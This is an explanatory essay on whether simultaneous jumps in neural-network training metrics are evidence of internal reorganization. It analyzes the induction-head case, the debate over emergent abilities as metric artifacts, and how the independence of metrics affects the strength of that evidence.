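# Simultaneous Jumps in Training Metrics as Evidence of Internal Reorganization in Neural Networks

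## What is measured during training, and what a joint jump is meant to show

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training is the search for good weights. At each step, a program runs the network on a batch of examples, computes a loss that is higher when the predictions are worse, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. At intervals, the program also saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint or snapshot. Researchers can later run the same test on every checkpoint and plot the results against training step.

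Most training metrics change gradually, but sometimes several change sharply within the same short stretch of training. Some researchers infer from this that the network has reorganized, meaning that a different internal mechanism now produces its outputs, and that the jump cannot be an artifact of a single metric. How strongly a joint jump supports these conclusions depends on what the metrics measure and on what besides reorganization could have made them jump together.

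### From single tokens to the loss curve

Much of the evidence comes from language models, which assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.05 gives 3.00, and a probability of 1 gives 0. The usual training curve shows the average loss over many thousands of tokens, which can hide a sudden change in a few of them. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on some skill, and within a few training steps the probability the model gives those tokens rises from 0.05 to 0.9. The loss on those tokens falls by 2.9, but the average loss falls by only 0.003, too little to notice on a graph.

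Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, start from the premise that many abrupt drops in loss, each on a different group of examples and at a different time, add up to a smooth curve. They trained a small model to add three-digit numbers and clustered the examples by the shape of their individual loss curves. The clusters matched digit positions in the answer. When they split each example's loss further, by the direction in which the weights had moved, they also identified the skill of carrying a digit. A smooth average loss curve is therefore poor evidence that there were no sudden changes.

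A sudden change in behaviour also doesn't show when the mechanism behind it formed. Reorganization here means that a different internal mechanism takes over producing the model's outputs within a short part of training. In gradual progress, the existing mechanism becomes more accurate, or a new one takes over across a long part of training. The two can mix, as in grokking, where a network learning modular arithmetic fits its training examples early, answers unseen ones at chance for a long time, and then improves on them steeply. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), measurements of the internals show the general solution growing throughout the flat period. The steep improvement comes when that solution dominates and the memorized one drops away. The general solution therefore forms slowly but takes over quickly, and only the takeover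 counts as reorganization.

### Four families of metric

Per-token loss is the simplest metric. It is computed by running a checkpoint on a fixed text, and gives one number for each token under study. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) took one token from each of 10,000 text samples and listed the losses in a fixed order, which gives every checkpoint a per-token loss vector. The loss depends only on the network's final output, the probability it assigns to the correct token, so two networks with quite different internals can have the same loss. Scores that combine these losses are metrics of the same kind. For example, the in-context learning score is the average loss at the 50th token of a passage minus the average loss at the 500th, which measures how much the model's predictions improve when it has read more.

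Probe accuracy measures how well a property of the input, such as the grammatical role of a word, can be predicted from a network's activations, the numbers that each layer produces as it processes a sentence. A researcher collects the activations from one layer for many sentences, labels each example with the property, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations alone. Probe accuracy is the share of new examples that the classifier gets right. It covers one layer at a time, and it shows that the information is present there but not that the network uses it. Treating this metric as continuous is questionable because each example scores either 1 or 0. Averaging over thousands of examples makes the curve look finely graded but doesn't remove the threshold inside each one, so the classifier's loss is safer to plot.

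Attention statistics are narrower still. In a transformer, the usual design of language models, an attention head is a component that, for each token, distributes weights adding up to 1 over that token and the ones before it, and passes information forward in those proportions. An attention statistic measures the share of a head's weight that falls on a chosen kind of position across a set of sequences. The best-known example, the prefix-matching score, uses random sequences that repeat and measures the share that goes to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. An induction head should attend to that token and then raise its probability as the next token. The score measures only the attention, so a head could score well without copying anything, and the score doesn't show whether later layers use the head's output.

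To measure functional outputs, a researcher records the model's complete output on each of a fixed set of inputs and joins the results into one long vector that represents the function the network computes. With 1,000 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this vector has 50 million entries, while the per-token loss vector for the same positions has 1,000. Distances between the vectors of successive checkpoints show how fast the function is changing. They don't show how the network computes it, so a change in mechanism that left the outputs unchanged would not appear.

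### The objection from thresholds

The argument from joint jumps is a reply to an objection that arose in research on model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that many of these jumps came from the scoring. More than 92% of the cases marked as emergent in BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, appeared under two metrics. One gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability, the other gives 1 if the whole output matches the target exactly, and both give 0 otherwise.

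If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability *p*, and errors on different tokens are independent, the probability of an exact match is *p*^10.

| Per-token accuracy *p* | Per-token loss (−log *p*) | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Exact match, *p*^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.85 | 0.16 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
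| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

Exact match gains 11 points as *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, then climbs from 0.11 to 0.82 with a smaller increase in *p*, from 0.8 to 0.98. A small test set exaggerates the contrast because a model with *p* at 0.5 will usually score zero on 100 questions and look wholly incapable.

The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues note. If the ten tokens were always all right or all wrong, exact match would equal *p* and there would be no distortion. Real models fall between these two cases. The multiple-choice score does not need this assumption. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form, in which a test measures the probability that some continuous score *Z* exceeds a threshold τ, and *Z* may cross τ arbitrarily slowly. With two options, raising the probability of the right one from 0.49 to 0.51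 turns a failure into a success.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers fixed and changed the scoring from exact match to the number of token edits needed to correct each answer, and the sharp curves became smooth. They also deliberately produced apparent "emergence" in image networks by counting a reconstructed image as a success only if its error fell below a cutoff. These experiments compare models of different sizes, but the arithmetic is the same when *p* rises with training steps, so anyone who reports a jump during a single run has to address the same objection. Schaeffer and colleagues state in their limitations section that they are not claiming real jumps never happen.

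The dispute remains unresolved. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, scored training checkpoints on two multiple-choice benchmarks by the probability of the correct answer and by the Brier score (a squared error on probabilities), and the turn still appeared under both. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, fairly object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic because it treats 2724 as close to a correct answer of 9724, when the two differ by one token but the error is 7,000. Their survey also covers evidence on the other side from Sun and Wang, who analyzed several thousand public models and found the classic sharp transition on none of twelve benchmarks.

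Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, doubt both camps. They trained many copies of the same model that differed only in their random starting point. Near the critical size, the copies fell into two groups, those that had learned the task and those that had not, and the groups stayed separate under a continuous loss. On this account, a jump from one model size to the next can be real for the plotted runs even though the chance of success rises smoothly with size. Barez and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others, and that nobody has a general way to tell which jumps in behaviour reflect a change of mechanism. This last point matters most for the inference from joint jumps, because a jump that appears under every scoring rule does not by itself show that the mechanism changed.

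### The reply, and what it takes for granted

In its strongest form, the reply is that no single scoring rule explains why a loss, a probe, an attention statistic and the outputs as a whole would all change sharply in the same window of training, so an event inside the network becomes the natural explanation. A scoring rule creates a jump by stretching one part of a smooth improvement, and different rules stretch different parts. Exact match, for example, passes one half when *p* reaches 0.79 for three-token answers, 0.93 for ten-token answers and 0.98 for thirty-token answers. If smooth improvement were all that was happening, metrics built differently should jump at different times, and those without a threshold should not jump at all unless they are steep for some other reason.

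Olsson and colleagues found a joint jump when induction heads formed. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland et al., 2024) divided training into stages using a different type of measure, one that reflects how freely the weights can shift without changing the loss. Most of those stages coincided with interpretable changes in both the internal structure and the behaviour of the models. Such agreement between the geometry of the loss and the pattern of attention is hard to explain as the effect of a threshold.

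The reply needs four premises, however, and a paper that reports a joint jump may have checked only some of them.

Agreement among metrics is weaker evidence of reorganization when the metrics are not independent. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6-million-parameter character-level model on Shakespeare and sampled text from it during training. Word length, vocabulary counts and two statistics of word spacing all shifted at roughly the same stage of training, while the loss stayed smooth. They took the agreement of "multiple independent, continuous metrics" as support for a reorganization, but every one of those metrics was computed from the same sampled text. Their main statistic is the variance of the number of correct words in a 21-word window, divided by the mean. For correct words it starts near 1 and falls,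 and for incorrect words it starts below 1 and rises toward 1. Suppose that a share *q* of the words is correct and that these words are placed at random. The count is then binomial, and the statistic equals 1 − *q* for correct words and *q* for incorrect ones. A rise in *q* from near 0 to near 1 would therefore produce both trends without any change in how the words are arranged, so the two curves may reflect only the share of correct words.

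Hong and Hong's sampling may also have reintroduced the threshold. They describe it as greedy, meaning that the model always emits its most probable character. A tiny shift in probability can then change one character and all the text that follows. Any statistic of that text is therefore subject to the threshold, even if its own formula is continuous, so we would expect the text statistics to jump while the loss stays smooth.

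Two curves that turn anywhere between the same two checkpoints will look simultaneous, so a joint jump may hide a lag. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 checkpoints for their large models and say that coincidence at that resolution is weaker evidence. Barez and colleagues describe a case with a real lag, in which attention to grammatical structure appeared first and accuracy on a grammar test improved afterwards. That order suggests more about the mechanism than simultaneous changes would have.

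*No outside factor moved all the metrics.* People who train a network change its settings on a schedule, especially the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. A scheduled change affects the whole network at once, so it could bend every curve at the same time. Olsson and colleagues compared their window with the schedules for learning rate, warmup (the gradual increase of the learning rate at the start) and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero), and found no match. This easy check rules out the simplest outside explanation, that a scheduled change in settings caused the jump.

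One assumption is that metrics that jump together reflect a single change. Kangaslahti and colleagues treat examples whose losses drop together as dependent on the same newly learned concept, but they warn that two distinct concepts may appear at the same time and merge into one cluster. A sharp transition can also come from many gradual changes. In controlled experiments that Barez and colleagues cite, many attention heads gradually took on induction-like behaviour, and their combined effect produced the sharp transition. A search for a single component that switched on at that moment would have found nothing.

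## The induction-head case: four signals in one window

The joint jump that Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 is the model for most later arguments of this kind. Four measurements changed during the same stretch early in the training of their language models, and the team attributed the coincidence to the formation of induction heads. According to the paper's contribution notes, the discovery began when Chris Olah noticed a bump in the loss curve of a two-layer model. He had the idea of checking which parts of the per-token loss changed most across the bump, and this led him to the connection with in-context learning. So the team had not chosen the four signals in advance. The coincidence may still be real, but people who start from one jump and look for others tend to report the ones they find.

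### How an induction head works

Suppose a text contains an invented name, Velora, which the model reads as two tokens, "Vel" and "ora". When "Vel" appears a second time, the best guess for the next token is "ora". The model can't get this from the statistics of its training text, because the name never occurred there. It can get it from the passage itself, using two attention heads in different layers:

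1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer (a previous-token head) attends to the token just before and copies information about it forward. The position of the first "ora" now carries the information that "Vel" came before it.
2. At the second "Vel", the induction head compares the current token with the information stored at each earlier position. The match is at "ora", so most of the head's attention goes there.
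3. The induction head copies the token it attends to into the output, which raises the probability of "ora".

The same procedure works for any pair of tokens. It needs two layers because how much a head attends to a position depends on the information already stored there, and without the previous-token head, the position of "ora" contains no information about "Vel". A standard one-layer model therefore has no induction heads.

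This mechanism is hard to identify from the weights of large models, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by whether they attend and copy in this way on repeated sequences of random tokens. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, in a comment published with the paper, tested the description in two-layer models. He replaced each head's attention with an idealized pattern and measured how much of the increase in loss from removing the head this reversed. For the previous-token head, the ideal pattern reversed 99% of the increase. For the induction head, a simple matching rule reversed about 65%, and matching on two preceding tokens added another 10%, which still leaves a sizeable part of the head's effect unexplained.

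### The models and their checkpoints

Olsson and colleagues analyzed 34 transformers, each trained once. The small models had one to six layers. Some had only attention layers, and others also had MLP layers, which process each position separately. Each small model trained for 10,000 steps on about 10 billion tokens, and the team saved 200 checkpoints, about one every 50 million tokens. The full-scale models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters and had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, mostly at step numbers that doubled each time. One checkpoint came at 2.15 billion tokens and, where the batch size stayed constant, the next came at about 4.3 billion.

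The thirty-four models provide less replication than thirty-four independent runs would, because the team did not repeat any run with a different random starting point, and all models that shared a dataset saw the same examples in the same order. An oddity at one place in a dataset would therefore have reached all the models sharing it at the same step. However, the same change also appeared in another set of small models that the team trained only on internet books.

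### The four signals

| Signal | Data behind it | Change in the window |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning score | Losses at the 50th and 500th tokens of 10,000 passages | Rises from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats |
| Prefix-matching score | Each head's attention on repeated random tokens | Jumps in the heads that become induction heads |
| Loss curve | Average loss on one token from each of the 10,000 passages | Falls faster than just before or just after, which leaves a bump |
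| Path in trajectory PCA | The same 10,000 losses, kept as a vector | Turns abruptly |

A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. A score of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token, on geometric average, about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. At 0.15 nats, the factor is 1.16. Positions 50 and 500 were arbitrary choices, so Olsson and colleagues also plotted the loss at every position. Before the window, the loss largely stopped improving with position around the 50th token, but afterwards it kept improving well beyond that.

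The score then stayed at about 0.4 nats for the rest of training in both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a passage, which the score does not cover.

The bump in the loss is small, but the average hides changes in a few tokens, so a visible bump suggests that the model's predictions changed on many tokens. Olsson and colleagues describe the bump as the only part of training where the loss curve is not convex, meaning that it steadily flattens everywhere else. This description is slightly too strong, since they also list an unexplained spike in the loss of their six-layer model with MLP layers.

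Trajectory PCA reduces the per-token loss vectors to two dimensions, so each model's training can be plotted as a path on a plane. The path changed direction in the highlighted window.

One-layer models showed none of the four changes. No induction heads formed, in-context learning never developed much, the loss had no bump and the path did not turn. We would expect this if induction heads were responsible, but one-layer models differ from deeper ones in many other ways, and Olsson and colleagues call the comparison "pretty weak evidence" by itself. They then altered the attention mechanism so that a single layer could form induction heads, and the jump appeared in one-layer models too.

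It is harder to tell how closely the four signals coincide than the plots suggest. Olsson and colleagues chose the highlighted window from the derivative of the in-context learning score, then drew the same band over the other curves. They did not separately estimate when the bump, the rise in prefix matching or the turn in the path occurred, but judged by eye that induction heads form in "exactly the same window".

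The paper also gives two windows for the change. The main text gives 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, the figure that Barez and colleagues repeat in their 2026 survey. The technical details give about 1 to 3 billion for the small models. The learning rate warmup ended at 1.5 billion tokens, inside this earlier window, so the claim that no scheduled change falls in the window does not hold for the small models.

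### What changed on individual tokens

Four curves that bend together show that something changed, but not what. To find out, Olsson and colleagues compared the model's loss on each token of the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* at the start and end of the window. Most of the changes were on tokens that occur several times in the paragraph. The model became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that appears repeatedly. It became worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appeared, because both earlier instances of "Mrs" had come before "Dursley" and the model now wrongly expected "Dursley" again.

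The model's worse prediction of "Potter" is better evidence of a copying mechanism than its improvement on "Dursleys". A model that was getting better at English in general might improve on "Dursleys", but that gives no reason for it to get worse on "Potter". A mechanism that copies whatever followed last time should produce exactly this error. The error also answers the objection from thresholds, because loss on a single token has no threshold, and rescoring a smooth improvement cannot make a token harder to predict.

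One paragraph is an anecdote, as the paper admits, and its systematic counterpart uses the vector of 10,000 token losses. Let *L*(start) and *L*(end) be a model's loss vectors at the two ends of the window. Their difference, scaled to length 1, gives a direction *u*:

*u* = (*L*(end) − *L*(start)) / ‖*L*(end) − *L*(start)‖

To see how a head relates to this change, Olsson and colleagues removed the head from a checkpoint, computed the loss vector again, and projected the difference onto *u*:

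effect of head *h* = (*L*(without *h*) − *L*(with *h*)) · *u*

The value was negative for induction heads, which means that removing one moves the model's losses back toward where they were before the window. This links the attention statistic to the change in behaviour much more closely than timing alone could, because the value is based on the pattern of changes across thousands of tokens.

However, in the six-layer attention-only model, removing a head that developed in the second half of training had a similar effect. It was not an induction head, and the team could not say what it was. The heads that formed in the window are therefore not the only ones whose removal moves the losses back along *u*.

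### The case for a causal link, and the doubts

Olsson and colleagues wanted to show more than an internal change. They hypothesized that induction heads provide most of the in-context learning in transformers of any size. In a wide variety of models, induction heads form when in-context learning rises sharply. They argued that two sharp transitions are unlikely to coincide so often by chance, so they are almost certainly connected, and the simplest explanation is that induction heads produce the rise. Since more than 75% of the final in-context learning forms in the window, one might naively credit induction heads with that share.

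The 75% figure holds only if the score started below 0.1 nats. If it rose from 0.15 to 0.4, the increase would be only 63% of the final value. Either percentage includes everything that raised the score during the window, so induction heads account for the whole increase only if nothing else useful formed at the same time.

One of the team's doubts was that the window might be when a model first learns to combine heads in different layers. That ability would make induction heads possible, along with other mechanisms that improve in-context learning. In that case the signals would still coincide, but it would be wrong to conclude that induction heads caused the improvement.

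Another doubt concerned the flat score after the window. The score is a difference between two losses, and the loss at the 50th token keeps falling throughout training. To keep its loss late in the passage 0.4 nats below that, a model probably has to make harder predictions there, and may use new mechanisms to do so. Olsson and colleagues therefore considered their argument stronger for the transition than for the end of training. They rated the evidence from coincidence as "medium" and correlational for every class of model, large and small.

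That rating seems right for the claim about in-context learning. The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that these networks reorganized internally. Chance is a poor explanation for four signals changing in the same window, and the errors on "Potter" point to a particular mechanism that began to influence the output. If the signals had a shared cause, such as learning to combine layers, that cause would itself be an internal reorganization.

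Later ablation experiments, which remove a component and measure the effect, gave causal evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only in the small models. Barez and colleagues point out that even this evidence is limited, because removing a head from a finished model shows that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, not that the head's formation caused the capability to develop.

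### What later experiments confirmed and narrowed

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, reproduced the joint timing in a much simpler setting. They trained two-layer attention-only models on short sequences containing two images, each with a label, followed by a third image from the same class as one of the two. Because the labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, the model could answer only by finding the matching image and copying its label. The model first learned to choose between the two labels present and plateaued at 50% accuracy. Then the loss fell suddenly to nearly zero while the heads began to attend to the correct label.

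Singh and colleagues then fixed parts of the computation in their finished form from the start of training and let the model learn the rest. They identified three parts: attending to the previous token, matching and copying. Each part learned on its own produced a fairly smooth loss curve, and the sudden drop came from having to learn them together. Adding image classes slowed the learning of matching, adding labels slowed the learning of copying, and either change delayed the drop.

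For natural text, the closest check comes from Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They saved 30 checkpoints over the first billion tokens, most of them early, and followed four metrics:

- the prefix-matching score
- how much a head's output directly raises the correct token's score
- the average rank of the correct token among all 50,257 possible tokens
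- the share of cases in which the correct token ranks first

All four metrics changed abruptly at about the same time, but accuracy rose slightly later. Accuracy counts the correct token only when it ranks first, so a climb from last place to second adds nothing. This threshold can make accuracy the late metric in a joint jump. Aoyama and colleagues also write that recall always improved after the two head-level metrics did, which suggests a short lag between the mechanism and the behaviour.

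Their main result is a formula for the date. If *B* is the number of sequences in a batch and *C* the number of tokens in each, induction heads emerge after *U* updates of the weights:

*U* = e^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Model size made no significant difference across the range from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Six of the configurations were run with three random seeds each, and the timing agreed closely across seeds, which the single runs of 2022 could not test.

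The original models, small and full-scale, all began with about a million tokens per step and contexts of 8,192 tokens. If, as the formula implies, these settings determine when the change happens, models of very different sizes should change at the same time, so their agreement is closer to one observation than to many. The formula does not transfer exactly to these models, though. It predicts the change at roughly 0.4 billion tokens, well before the 1 to 3 billion observed, perhaps because the data and learning-rate schedules differed.

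When the change happens also depends on the task. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time to emergence grows with the square of the context length in a minimal artificial task. Aoyama and colleagues found that in natural text the change took fewer updates when contexts were longer, and they suspect this is because each update then covers more tokens.

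Other results weaken the link between the individual signals and what they are supposed to measure. The in-context learning score does not always plateau at 0.4 nats. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) followed models of 360 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters, and in all of them the score declined during training because predictions of early tokens improved more than predictions of later ones. The score can therefore fall while predictions improve throughout the passage, which supports the 2022 concern about measuring a difference between two losses.

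The prefix-matching score also leaves out the head's copying. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) compared two ways of finding the training examples that promote induction heads, and the one based on prefix matching alone did worse than the one that covered the whole head, including its copying. A jump in prefix matching shows when the attention pattern forms, but the copying may mature at a different time.

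Ablations in public models have given mixed results. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the single strongest induction head from small open models and measured performance on a copying task. The effect was significant in three models and weak or absent in the GPT-2 family, and removing the MLP block from the same layer hurt performance as much or more. But a weak effect from removing one head does not prove that induction heads are unimportant. Singh and colleagues found that removing the strongest head lowered their model's accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the weaker induction heads together could do nearly the same job.

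Later work has weakened the broad hypothesis about in-context learning more than the observation of joint timing. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified a separate kind of induction head that copies whole words by meaning and handles tasks such as translating single words. When they removed the ordinary token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated word for word. Repeated random tokens have no meaning to copy, so a jump in prefix matching measured on them may reveal little about when the meaning-copying heads developed.

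## How independent the metrics are

Several metrics that jump together are better evidence than one only if any of them could have jumped without the others. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) explains that if each of *m* methods fails independently with probability *f*, they all fail together with probability *f*^*m*. Three independent methods that each fail one time in five will all fail together only one time in 125. But methods that share a flaw can all fail at once, and their agreement then gives only an illusion of robustness.

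His main example comes from evolutionary biology. Nearly all of twelve mathematical models predicted that selection between groups of organisms should rarely matter. The biologist Michael Wade then bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found that group selection could overpower selection between individuals. Wade went back to the models and found that they relied on a common set of five unrealistic assumptions, each of which biased the results against group selection. Every model contained at least three of these assumptions, and five models contained all five. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection and others were sceptical, which made the shared bias harder to notice.

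### How metrics come to depend on each other

Some metrics move together because of simple algebra. The in-context learning score is the difference between two losses, so plotting all three gives only two independent metrics. Attention weights add up to 1. If a head attends more to the token an induction head should attend to, its total attention to other tokens must fall, so a graph of that fall is not a separate finding.

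Metrics can also depend on each other because they use the same test data. If a test set contains a lot of repeated boilerplate, every loss computed on it will drop more sharply when the model learns to copy than it would on ordinary text. An easy remedy is to compute each metric on a separate portion of the text. This keeps the quirks of one sample from affecting every metric, but the metrics may still be linked in other ways.

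A link through shared activations is harder to spot. An attention sink is an early token, usually the first, that draws a large share of attention although it carries little information. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) followed three metrics through the training of two models from the open Pythia family, with 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters:

- the rate of attention sinks
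- the norm, or length, of the first token's activation vector
- the entropy of the activations, which is low when most of their variation lies along one direction

All three changed together at around step 1,000 of 143,000.

Part of this coincidence is unavoidable, because the paper proves that a first-token vector much longer than the others must create one dominant direction. Suppose the first token in a 100-token passage has a vector of length 1,000 and the other 99 have vectors of length 1. The first token contributes 1,000,000 of the total squared length of 1,000,099, so the entropy must be close to zero whatever directions the other 99 vectors point in. The norm and the entropy are therefore nearly the same metric.

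The paper argues that these huge activations also drive the sinks, but *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that separated the two. Researchers weakened the gradients flowing through one part of the attention mechanism. This suppressed the huge activations, but the sinks persisted, so sinks can exist without them. In an ordinary run the two still appear together, so their dates aren't independent, but the experiment shows that the sink rate and the norm measure different things.

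Finally, two metrics with no formula, text or activations in common may still measure the same behaviour. Olsson and colleagues supplemented the prefix-matching score with a second measure of prefix matching, computed almost entirely from the weights. It sums the eigenvalues of the matrix a head uses to compare the current token with the token before each earlier position. A large positive sum means that the head attends more to positions where the two tokens match. In the small models, this measure correlated well with the attention-based score. The agreement is good evidence that the score measures prefix matching, but it adds much less to the evidence about timing, because both measures rise when the same heads form.

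### The induction-head signals

Three of the four signals in the induction-head case come from one table of losses. Olsson and colleagues ran each checkpoint on 10,000 passages of 512 tokens and saved the loss on every token, about 5.1 million numbers per checkpoint. If ℓ is the list of those losses, the average loss, the in-context learning score and each coordinate in trajectory PCA all have the form

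metric = *w* · ℓ + constant

where *w* is a list of weights. For the average loss, *w* is 1/10,000 on one randomly chosen token in each passage and zero elsewhere. For the score, it is 1/10,000 on every 50th token and −1/10,000 on every 500th. The PCA coordinates use the same 10,000 random tokens as the average loss, with weights calculated from the checkpoints themselves.

Weighted sums of the same per-token losses don't have to move together. Only about 20 of the 10,000 random tokens fall at position 50, and about 20 at position 500, so the average loss and the in-context learning score share passages but hardly any tokens. The score can also rise when a model's predictions get worse. In small attention-only models, removing almost any head other than an induction head increased the score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the damaged model gets worse at ordinary prediction, which leaves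 more tokens for in-context learning to help with.

During the window, though, the two signals largely measure the same improvement. Suppose a new mechanism leaves the loss at position 50 unchanged and lowers it by 0.25 nats at position 500, which matches the rise in the score that the paper reports. Suppose also that the improvement grows with the logarithm of the position between those two points. The loss averaged over all 512 positions then falls by about 0.15 nats. On these assumptions, the bump in the loss curve could have been predicted from the jump in the score alone.

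The prefix-matching score is more independent than the other metrics because it uses neither the 10,000 passages nor any losses. To compute it, the team generated 25 random tokens, repeated the sequence four times, and averaged each head's attention to the relevant earlier tokens over ten such examples. The score could also have jumped without a change in the losses, since a head can attend to the right token without copying it. The four metrics are therefore closer to two independent signals, a change in the losses and a change in attention.

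### What a probe adds

Probe accuracy depends on labels chosen by the researcher, which the loss doesn't use. How independent it is of the loss varies with the layer and the property being probed. In most language models, the score of each possible next token is close to a linear function of the final layer's activations, so a linear probe that predicts the next token from that layer will largely repeat the loss. A probe for grammatical role in a middle layer is less closely tied to the loss, because the model may represent the role for some time during training before later layers use it.

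Researchers usually train a new probe at every checkpoint, which limits what the curve can show. Suppose that between two checkpoints the activations *h* change to *Ah*, where *A* is an invertible matrix. A linear probe with weights *w* on the old activations has an exact counterpart with weights *wA*⁻¹ on the new ones, since

(*wA*⁻¹)(*Ah*) = *wh*

If a network starts encoding a property in a completely different way, a newly trained probe can still make the same predictions as the old one, so probe accuracy need not change. A researcher can detect this change by training one probe at an early checkpoint and applying it unmodified to later checkpoints. If the old probe fails while new probes do as well as before, the encoding has changed but the information is still there. If new probes suddenly improve, the property has become easier to read from that layer.

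Retraining also adds noise, because each probe has different random starting weights and makes different errors, so its accuracy varies for reasons unrelated to the network. Averaging the accuracy of several probes per checkpoint, all trained on the same examples, reduces this noise. A second probe, trained to predict a fixed, arbitrary label for each word, can serve as a control. If the control probe improves at the same checkpoint, the activations have become easier to classify in general, and the jump is not specific to grammar.

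### Coincidence as a likelihood ratio

How much a coincidence should change someone's mind depends on a ratio of two probabilities:

likelihood ratio = P(the jumps coincide, given one change) / P(the jumps coincide, given no common change)

Multiplying the odds someone gave to a single change beforehand by this ratio gives the odds they should hold afterwards.

In the small models of 2022, the window from 1 to 3 billion tokens covers 20% of training. Suppose three metrics each jump once and, without a common change, each jump is equally likely to fall anywhere in training. If the metrics are independent, the probability that all three jump in that window by chance is 0.2³, or 0.008. If they are really one metric in three forms, it is 0.2.

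Suppose also that a single change would put all three jumps in the window with probability 0.9, which allows for some lag. The ratio is then about 112 for independent metrics and 4.5 for copies. A reader who began at 10 to 1 against a single change would end at 11 to 1 in favour if the metrics were independent, but still at about 2 to 1 against if they were copies.

These figures assume that someone fixed the window before looking at the curves. If the researcher draws it around a jump, chance agreement becomes much more likely:

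| How the researcher chose the 20% window | Three independent metrics | Three copies of one metric |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 0.008 | 0.2 |
| Drawn around the jump in one of the metrics | 0.04 | 1 |
| Placed wherever all three jumps fit | 0.104 | 1 |

The 0.04 applies only to jumps far enough from the start and end of training that no part of the window is cut off. The 0.104 is the probability that three random dates all lie within a fifth of training of each other, which is 3*w*² − 2*w*³ for a window of width *w*. For copies, a window drawn around the jumps gives a ratio of 1, which is no evidence.

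Olsson and colleagues drew their window from the in-context learning score. If the loss-based signals count as one metric, prefix matching is the only other signal that could have missed the window, and it had a 0.2 chance of landing there in a small model. The ratio from timing alone is then at most 5. Testing many models strengthened their argument, but many of those models shared data and settings, so multiplying 0.2 by itself once per model would be wrong. Real jumps also cluster in early training, so even 0.2 is probably too low.

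In this calculation, "independent" means independent if there was no common change. Metrics that all respond to one event will be correlated, and they must be for simultaneous jumps to be evidence of that event. Schupbach makes this point in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, where he argues against defining diverse evidence as uncorrelated evidence. He also objects that a rival explanation may make the results agree even if the hypothesis is false, which applies here too.

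The effect on the ratio can be large. Suppose that, if no reorganization took place, there is a 5% chance that something else moved all three metrics at once, and otherwise they jumped at unrelated dates. The probability of a coincidence without reorganization rises from 0.008 to

0.95 × 0.008 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.053

and the ratio falls from 112 to 17. Adding more metrics barely helps. However many there are, the bottom of the ratio can't fall below 0.045, so the ratio can't exceed 20. Ruling out the rival explanation would do more for the argument than a hundred further curves.

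Schupbach ultimately favours the view that evidence is diverse to the extent that it eliminates rival explanations. His example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles suspended in a fluid. Robert Brown first saw it in pollen and suspected that the pollen itself was responsible. Testing more kinds of pollen would have added less and less evidence. Finding that inorganic particles jittered in the same way ruled out any explanation based on living matter.

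By the same reasoning, researchers who suspect that a scoring threshold caused a jump can add a metric without one, and those who suspect an oddity in the test set can add a metric computed on other text. The eigenvalue measure adds little evidence about timing, but it helps with both problems because it uses text only to identify which earlier heads attend to the previous token.

### Estimating an effective number of metrics

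Most sets of metrics fall somewhere between fully independent and fully redundant. Soler, Trizio and colleagues (2012), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*, call a result robust if it holds under several derivations that are "at least partially" independent. For training curves, a researcher can roughly estimate how independent the metrics are by measuring whether they also move together when there are no sudden changes.

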